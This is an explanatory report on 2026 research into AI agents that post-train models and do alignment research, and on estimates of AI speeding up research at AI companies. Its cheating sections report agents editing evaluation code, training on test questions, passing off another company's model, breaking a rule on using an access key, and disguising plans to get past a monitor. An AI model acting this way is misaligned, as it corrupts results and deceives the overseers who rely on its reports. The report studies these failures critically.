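The early gains are less impressive than they look, because base models often fail by not answering in the format that the test expects. On GPQA, where random guessing would get 25%, the base models scored 8.5%, and the models that Opus 4.6 trained only reached the level of guessing. Excluding function calling, those models did about as well overall as base models given a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol has passed that point, and the models it trained beat the prompted base models on every benchmark.

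Function calling was also where agents first beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official model, even though Hugging Face had trained its version for tool use. Rank and colleagues count a third win on GPQA, where an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. But that test has 448 questions, so the difference is about nine questions and could easily be chance.

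### Why one target is easier than a general assistant

Google's Gemma has to hold a conversation, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. Training that improves one of these abilities can damage another. DeepSeek's first intermediate model, for example, got better at following instructions but worse at maths. An agent in PostTrainBench that trains a model for function calling doesn't face this problem, because its score doesn't drop if the model gets worse at everything else.

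The official models' 51.1% comes from four models that each took all seven tests, while an agent's score comes from 28 models, each specialized for one test. The gap between agents and human teams is therefore wider than the difference between their scores.

Function calling is also particularly well suited to being taught by an agent. A program can check each command exactly, good training data is freely available, and the base models failed almost completely at a skill that small models can learn quickly. Competition maths has exact answers too, but agents have made little progress on it because the model needs to reason better, and that improvement is hard to produce.

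### Cheating

In early trials, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded a finished instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and had a language model review the code, training scripts and data from every run. As they added more agents, the reviewing model flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning that the training data contained or closely followed the test questions. Five agents produced these cases, 12 of which came from Opus 4.6's 84 runs.

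Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, and a comment in its script said this was to "overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training scripts as if they were new examples, and once added "_custom" to the function names but left the problems unchanged. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work and admitted this in a note in the code.

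Other cases are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 trained its model on a public coding dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which a careful engineer could also do by accident. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target those failures. Engineers routinely study their models' errors, but here the errors came from the final test, so the test shaped the training data.

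GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89% result, repeatedly trained on the function-calling test when working with three of the four base models. The public dataset labels the test questions "train", and the agent often did not identify them as the test. The 89% figure is therefore valid only if the judge was right to clear the run that produced it. Later agents have averaged more than 90% across all four models, which makes the 89% result more plausible.

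The same agent also broke a rule against using its OpenAI access key for anything except running the evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. An agent can therefore break a rule it has understood without intending to deceive anyone, and this becomes more likely as runs get longer.

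Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, since the best agent was flagged most often. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, while some of the weakest agents cheated openly. There is better evidence that capable agents cheat in ways that are harder to spot, since Opus 4.6 was the agent that disguised its copying.

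### How the researchers corrected the scores

When the judge finds cheating, the run receives the base model's score. This keeps gains from cheating out of the results, but it makes a low average hard to interpret. If an agent scores 90% in one run on function calling and the judge disqualifies two others, those two receive the base model's 1.5%. The agent's average is then (90 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 31%, with a standard deviation of 51 points. The published figures for GPT-5.1 Codex Max on function calling are 30.8% and 50.8 points. Two failed training runs would produce the same numbers, so readers can't tell from the average alone whether an agent cheated or failed to train the model well.

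The penalty is also mild. An agent whose training has failed will get roughly the base score anyway, so it has nothing to lose by submitting someone else's model. This matters little in a one-off test, but if a company used the same scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent would learn that it loses nothing by cheating whenever honest work has failed.

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cheating or flag runs in which none occurred. The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July to make reward hacking harder, and version 1.2 in September to make the scores and verdicts more reliable. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes four separate judges that now review an agent's run.

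Using a judge does not remove the score inflation that comes from testing many versions and keeping the best. This inflation probably also raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. Suppose an agent trains ten equally good models, each with a 10% chance of solving any one of the AIME's 30 problems. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 19% on average. Before submitting the model with the highest test score from the search, *TrainExplorer* runs the test on it three more times and reports the average. This removes most of the luck in a single run, but a model that happens to suit those 30 problems keeps its advantage.

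### Sticking with the first plan

Every agent in Rank and colleagues' study relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict good example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting the data and settings, and some wrote up to ten versions of one training script. Many stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually finished within two or three hours, and agents that had 20 hours often used less than ten.

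According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim and colleagues, 2026), the agents could repair broken code and train repeatedly, but they rarely changed their initial strategy when the results were poor. *TrainExplorer* measures how often an agent changes its training objective or data source between training runs. Claude Code did so 9.5% of the time. In one HumanEval run, it reached its best score after a little over four hours and spent the rest of its time changing the data mixture without improving the score.

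*TrainExplorer* is also the name of a system designed to fix this. Before training starts, one agent reads summaries of more than 300 research papers and lists strategies that might suit the task. Three other agents then propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result. They change one part of the process at a time so they can tell which change helped. The system switched strategy 37.5% of the time. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code.

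In a test with the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage, and to 34.2% when the agents could change several parts at once. Planning and changing one part at a time therefore both seem to help. The system's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because the scores of several agents in the original study varied by about that much between runs.

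*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) instead gives the agent less freedom. It provides detailed procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log, and requires the agent to use a particular training program rather than write its own. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%. In tests on Qwen3-4B, removing only the training procedure reduced the score from 32.6% to 20.2%, which is lower than the score without any of the procedures.

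Part of the improvement in *AutoTrainess* therefore comes from people's experience, which the researchers wrote down in advance. One of their procedures gives the agent 15 random test examples with the correct answers after each round, so that it can work out what is going wrong. The agent could also use these examples to cheat by writing training data to match them, which is what Rank and colleagues' judge flags as contamination.

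### Training agents on the records of earlier runs

In the work described so far, people improve the agent's instructions and tools. Two projects from late 2026 instead train the agent's model to be better at training models. Both use records of every command, result and correction from earlier runs.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks from research papers and existing tests. Frontier models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions after removing those that involved cheating or bad habits or failed to improve the model being trained. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 29.9%. The number of pairs on which it completed at least one successful training run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28.

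Training a model on successful runs works better when the runs are also filtered for good behaviour. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6, the trained model scored 53.3% when the researchers kept only records that passed two filters, one for an improved final result and one for good behaviour. It scored 26.1% with the first filter alone and 30.7% with the second alone. A run can end well despite poor decisions along the way, and a model trained on its record learns those decisions too. It could also learn to cheat from any run in which the filters missed cheating.

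Zheng and colleagues tried to remove bad decisions more precisely. They collected 350 complete runs and divided them into about 90,000 decisions, such as which data to use or when to stop. GLM-5.3 judged each decision three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They then trained GLM-5.3 on the runs, keeping messages linked to poor decisions as context but not training the model to imitate them. Its score rose from 36.6% to 48.2%, compared with 45.6% when it was trained on the full runs.

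GLM-5.3 graded the data that made it better at training other models, although people checked a sample of its judgements. Nearly half of the 11.7-point gain came from HealthBench, where the original study used a language model to grade the answers. The training data also overlapped with HumanEval, but that benchmark contributed only about half a point.

Neither project demonstrates recursive self-improvement. The trained agents went on to train small models, which were not used in the next round. Gao and colleagues say they have not used their improved model to train its successor. They also trained it on tasks similar to those in PostTrainBench, so it isn't clear how much it learned about training models in general.

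### Which scores are comparable

All these projects report PostTrainBench scores, but they ran the benchmark in different ways.

| Project | Version and models | Chip | Agent before | Agent after | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoTrainess* | Seven tests, four models | Nvidia H20 | 23.2% | 26.9% | 51.1% |
| *TrainExplorer* | Seven tests, four models | Nvidia H100 | 31.7% | 39.0% | 51.1% |
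| RSI-Dojo | Version 1.1, seven tests, four models | Weaker than H100 | 13.1% | 29.9% | 51.1% |
| *RSI-Prime* | Version 1.2, six tests, Qwen3-4B only | Nvidia H100 | 36.6% | 48.2% | 61.2% |

The "before" and "after" scores within each row are comparable, but small differences between rows mean little. For example, GPT-5.4 in plain Codex scored 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' study, 19.0% in the later public results that *TrainExplorer* lists, and 23.2% when Yu and colleagues ran it. Gao and colleagues also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had chosen in their published runs. This made choosing data, one of the agent's hardest decisions, easier.

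The *RSI-Prime* score isn't directly comparable with the others, because version 1.2 leaves out function calling, where the agents score highest, and Qwen3-4B starts from a higher score than the other base models. The right comparison is with other agents on the same version and base model. Zheng and colleagues list 53.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 50.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Alibaba's official model.

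On this version, Fable 5.1 beat the official model at creative writing, health advice and programming, but scored only 25.3% in competition maths, against the official model's 53.3%. Distillation may explain part of this pattern. Gao and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 used another model as a teacher, but only for writing and health advice. The rules allow this if the teacher runs on the agent's own machine, so a high score can partly reflect the quality of the teacher the agent found. They also let the agent choose the teacher without asking anyone.

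### How this differs from training a frontier model

The most obvious difference is scale. The largest model in PostTrainBench has about 4 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3-Base. The agent gets ten hours on one chip to improve a base model that someone else has already trained. Alibaba's reinforcement learning on its 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model took almost 1,800 times as many GPU hours. Training on many chips also brings problems that these agents don't face, such as keeping thousands of processors working together when some fail.

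Mistakes are also cheap here. A full ten-hour run costs about $30 in computing, so Opus 4.5's first attempt, which timed out, cost less than $20. Agents rely heavily on this low cost. In the *AutoTrainess* tests on Qwen3-4B, the agent went from training to testing 111 times and kept only seven improvements. No company could work like that with full-size training runs. But companies also test ideas on small models before they commit to a large run, and an agent that can do 111 cheap experiments overnight could be useful there long before anyone trusts it with the large run.

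The breadth of the goal may be the hardest difference to overcome. PostTrainBench gives the agent one score to raise and a program that computes it. The developer of a general assistant has to decide how much maths ability to give up for better writing, which requests the model should refuse, and when it is good enough to release. In PostTrainBench, people make all these decisions before a run begins, by choosing the tests and the rules.

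## AI agents doing alignment research

The agents in PostTrainBench tried to make models more capable. Researchers have also given agents problems in alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by being honest and refusing to help with crimes. In 2026, agents made fast progress on alignment problems that were scored numerically but did badly on open-ended research questions.

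### Weak supervisors and strong students

Much alignment training relies on people to judge a model's answers. This gets harder as models improve, because few people could check a million lines of complicated code. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a weak model in place of the human judge.

1. They train a small model on correct answers to some task. This model is the weak supervisor.
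2. The supervisor labels new examples, making some mistakes, and they train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the share is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct answers gets 1.

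A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot about the task in earlier training, and flawed labels may be enough to bring out that knowledge. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they changed the loss function to encourage confident predictions. Results were much poorer on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which is closer to real alignment work. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) addresses the open question of whether ordinary training can be proved to produce this effect without damaging the student's other abilities.

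Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with human supervisors is imperfect. A future model will be good at predicting human judgments, so it may learn to reproduce human mistakes, whereas GPT-4's training was unlikely to have taught it what mistakes a much smaller model makes. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human writing at the level of the correct answers. A model that surpasses people would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

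### Agents working on weak supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. In five days they recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

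The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. They worked for 800 hours in total, or 100 eight-hour days, while the two people had 14 days between them and only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from choosing whatever suited those particular test questions.

New tasks are a better test of the agents' methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding on such tasks, while the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student model worse at coding.

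The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small models, so it is unclear how the method that recovered 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to how they extracted Sonnet 4's preferences, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. This is the only test at that scale, and it gives no evidence that the methods carry over to large models.

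The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the supervisor. Others worked out correct answers from the scoring system by resubmitting a set of answers with one changed and comparing the scores. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

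### Ten alignment failures

Other agents have worked directly on safety failures. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that reduced several kinds of failure with little human help. In a broader study in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents tackle ten failures, mostly one at a time. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It was later retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is more accurate because the agents worked only on failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

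For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents to see whether the improvement generalized.

| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | A different family of disguises |
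| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
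| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants | Choices between points and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

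The researchers picked models that still had a lot of room to improve, each with between 2 and 7 billion weights. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. The agent reads a shared survey of published methods and the results of earlier attempts, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
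3. A monitor, which also runs on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns the scores.

The agents could retrain the model's weights, add steering vectors to its activations or change how it chooses its next token. They could build their own training data or use permitted public datasets. The rules forbade test questions and text written by Claude or any larger model, so the agents couldn't simply train the model to imitate a better-behaved one. About three-quarters of the methods used the model's own output as training data. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on answers in which it had not given in to the user.

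### Scoring and side effects

For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score. The formula for weak supervision uses a different ceiling. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps, the geometric mean is 0.4, while the ordinary average is 0.57. If the model doesn't improve on one of the tests, the score is zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting a difficult test.

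Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which a Claude model invents new scenarios, talks to the trained model and grades its worst behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence that they transfer than the earlier Sonnet 4 trial, although these models were still much smaller than frontier ones. Using several tests seems to have mattered, since gains didn't generalise when the agents worked on only one.

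To check for side effects, the researchers gave each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 tests of following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could lower a test score by about 11 points and still pass.

The reported methods mostly preserved general knowledge and arithmetic, though the one for reward hacking lowered arithmetic scores by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten suggests a real effect. Anthropic's announcement describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve capability,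 and that their check only rules out a collapse.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

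Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have fixed some of those. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, and because the scores are noisy, their best score is partly luck.

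Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure is for their best methods and the human figure is an average over the researchers' ideas. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human idea.

More surprisingly, the agents did about equally well whether they started from a researcher's idea or chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each. This suggests that for a failure with good tests and a large literature, an experienced researcher's suggestion adds little to a search that can try 150 things. It doesn't show that human research is unnecessary, since all the agents began by reading the published literature, most of it presumably written by people.

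### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. This is closer to what a company would need if each model were to help align its successor. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

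The agent worked on all ten failures together and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to suspect it was being tested.

This is a promising result, but the two percentages don't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent chose its data to score well on Petri, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been in the main experiment. The released model's training also had to address far more than ten failures. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can introduce new bad behaviors.

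People still set the goals and the rules for accepting a solution, while Claude wrote the data. The resulting model didn't train the next one, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate a complete self-improvement loop.

### Cheating by the alignment agents

Opus 4.8 flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent made training data that imitated a test, or described a forbidden plan in a way meant to get it past the monitor. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

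The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only cheating that Opus 4.8 detected in the work of other copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to write about its misbehaviour in its reasoning, though a future model may not do so.

### Research questions without a score

Chen and colleagues' agents always had a clear measure of progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on two questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far they can be controlled. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives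 data unlike its training data.

For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both agent-written papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work,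 a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Both agents finished having spent less than half of their Claude budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, most of the same problems appeared, although that agent did find a suitable real-world dataset.

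The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers had not yet tested stronger models such as Claude Fable 5. Still, the papers were poor. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended accepting them either, although a more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

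Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But the agents had trouble judging which experiments would settle a question and when to start over. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents received a score after each half-hour of training, so they needed much less of this judgment. Because both studies used the same underlying model, this probably explains most of the difference between their results.

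### Keeping pace with capabilities research

The main argument for automating alignment research is that it may otherwise fall behind capabilities research, part of which AI already does. If capabilities research speeds up while alignment research is still limited by human working hours, less alignment work will be done before each new model. Wen and colleagues say that there are far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them, and that agents could take over the well-specified problems, leaving people time for the vaguer ones. Agents are also cheap enough to run in large numbers, so the quantity of attempts may make up for poor judgement about what to try.

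Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment results are much harder to grade than capabilities results. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and try again, but an alignment researcher ultimately wants to know how a model will behave in situations where it could do serious harm, and can't safely test it in them. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real case. People often misjudge this, and agents trained to win their approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice. This could lead a company to release a dangerous model with a convincing safety assessment, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the work.

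Agents may also share the flaws they are supposed to fix. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, so studies that seem to confirm each other may all rest on the same wrong assumption. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, monitored the code, looked for cheating and ran the Petri tests. The ban on training with Claude's text blocked the most direct way for its flaws to reach the student, but Claude could still overlook a problem at every other stage. Using teams of agents may not help, since Anthropic has found that they produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

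Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of task avoids the worst of this, because tests chosen in advance measure whether a fix works. That is a good answer for sycophancy or jailbreaks, where people can build several different tests and keep one hidden. But they acknowledge that it doesn't help with a failure nobody has thought to test for, or one too rare to show up in a few hundred questions. People also still have to decide whether good scores mean a model is safe to release, which is the judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

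In a more ambitious reply, Anthropic accepts that alignment problems are often "fuzzier" than capabilities problems but hopes that agents will discover general methods of weak supervision. Developers could then use those methods to train agents on work that people can't grade reliably, such as planning a research project. This is why Anthropic chose weak supervision as the problem for the nine agents. But researchers can measure the recovered gap only where they know the correct answers. They would have to trust that a method that works there also works where they can't check, and the agents' second-best method didn't even carry over from chat to coding. Bowkis and colleagues consider such generalisation one of two leading approaches, alongside breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check, but regard both as unsolved.

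Even with good tests, alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try so many ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, whereas some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to make 150 attempts. More chips would shorten the wait, but capabilities researchers will also want them.

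## How much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The alignment agents worked on problems that researchers had prepared for them. Inside AI companies, models also help with the research behind the next models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their models do, but these don't directly measure how much sooner better models arrive as a result. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

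### What the companies report about themselves

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how this eightfold increase affects a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

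A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose a researcher's output is

Y = C^α · R^(1−α),

where C is the amount of code, R is all the other work, and α is the importance of coding. If C rises eightfold and R stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^α. With α = 0.4, that is 2.3. If half of the new code is padding, the useful increase is only fourfold and output rises by a factor of 1.7. If the code is all useful but α is 0.25, the factor is again 1.7.

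Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September 2026, it put the share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The rise may also make Claude's progress look more sudden than it was, because a small improvement in the model can move many tasks past the threshold for leading if they were just below it.

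Anthropic also gives models a fixed engineering task, which is to speed up code that trains a small language model, and scores them by the speed-up they achieve. This tests one skill cleanly, but making the code ten times faster doesn't speed up Anthropic's research by the same factor. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, and training code is itself only one part of research.

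In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means AI that can complete a clearly specified piece of research on which an experienced person would spend a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long.

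OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) interprets one of the company's graphs as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage was consuming about $7,500 worth of model output per day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that is the price charged to customers, the cost to OpenAI is probably much lower. Either way, spending measures how much researchers use AI, which could double without doubling their results.

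### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on Anthropic's internal records. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

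According to a METR list quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the information Anthropic gave METR included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, staff numbers, internal surveys, the amount of code written and the amount spent on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

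The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its research long before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the models' scores but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR's estimate therefore depends on tests that Anthropic ran.

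### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which uses a formula from educational testing to combine benchmark scores. In this formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model scores 50% when C equals D, 88% when C is two units higher than D, and 98% when it is four units higher. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Each model's score on the index is its C, converted to a convenient scale.

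This allows comparing models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough benchmarks overlap. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, its version of the index covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few scores link the two sets, so a number on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with one on Epoch's.

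METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In points, dprkay takes the recent trend to be about 29 a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, and at that rate Anthropic would have needed almost two years to gain 29 points. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR describes the past year's progress on benchmarks as equal to that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

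METR's overall judgement is less precise than this calculation. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team did not fully agree on this judgement, which also draws on interviews and internal records, including evidence that METR couldn't publish.

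The wider range is the better one to use because the narrower interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because benchmark scores don't show how much harder one task is than another. Suppose a new model solves 20 tasks that no earlier model could. This takes a small rise in capability if the tasks are all only slightly harder than those already solved, but a large one if their difficulty is spread over a wide range. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but assuming a wide range makes recent progress look faster.

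### A jump or a lasting change

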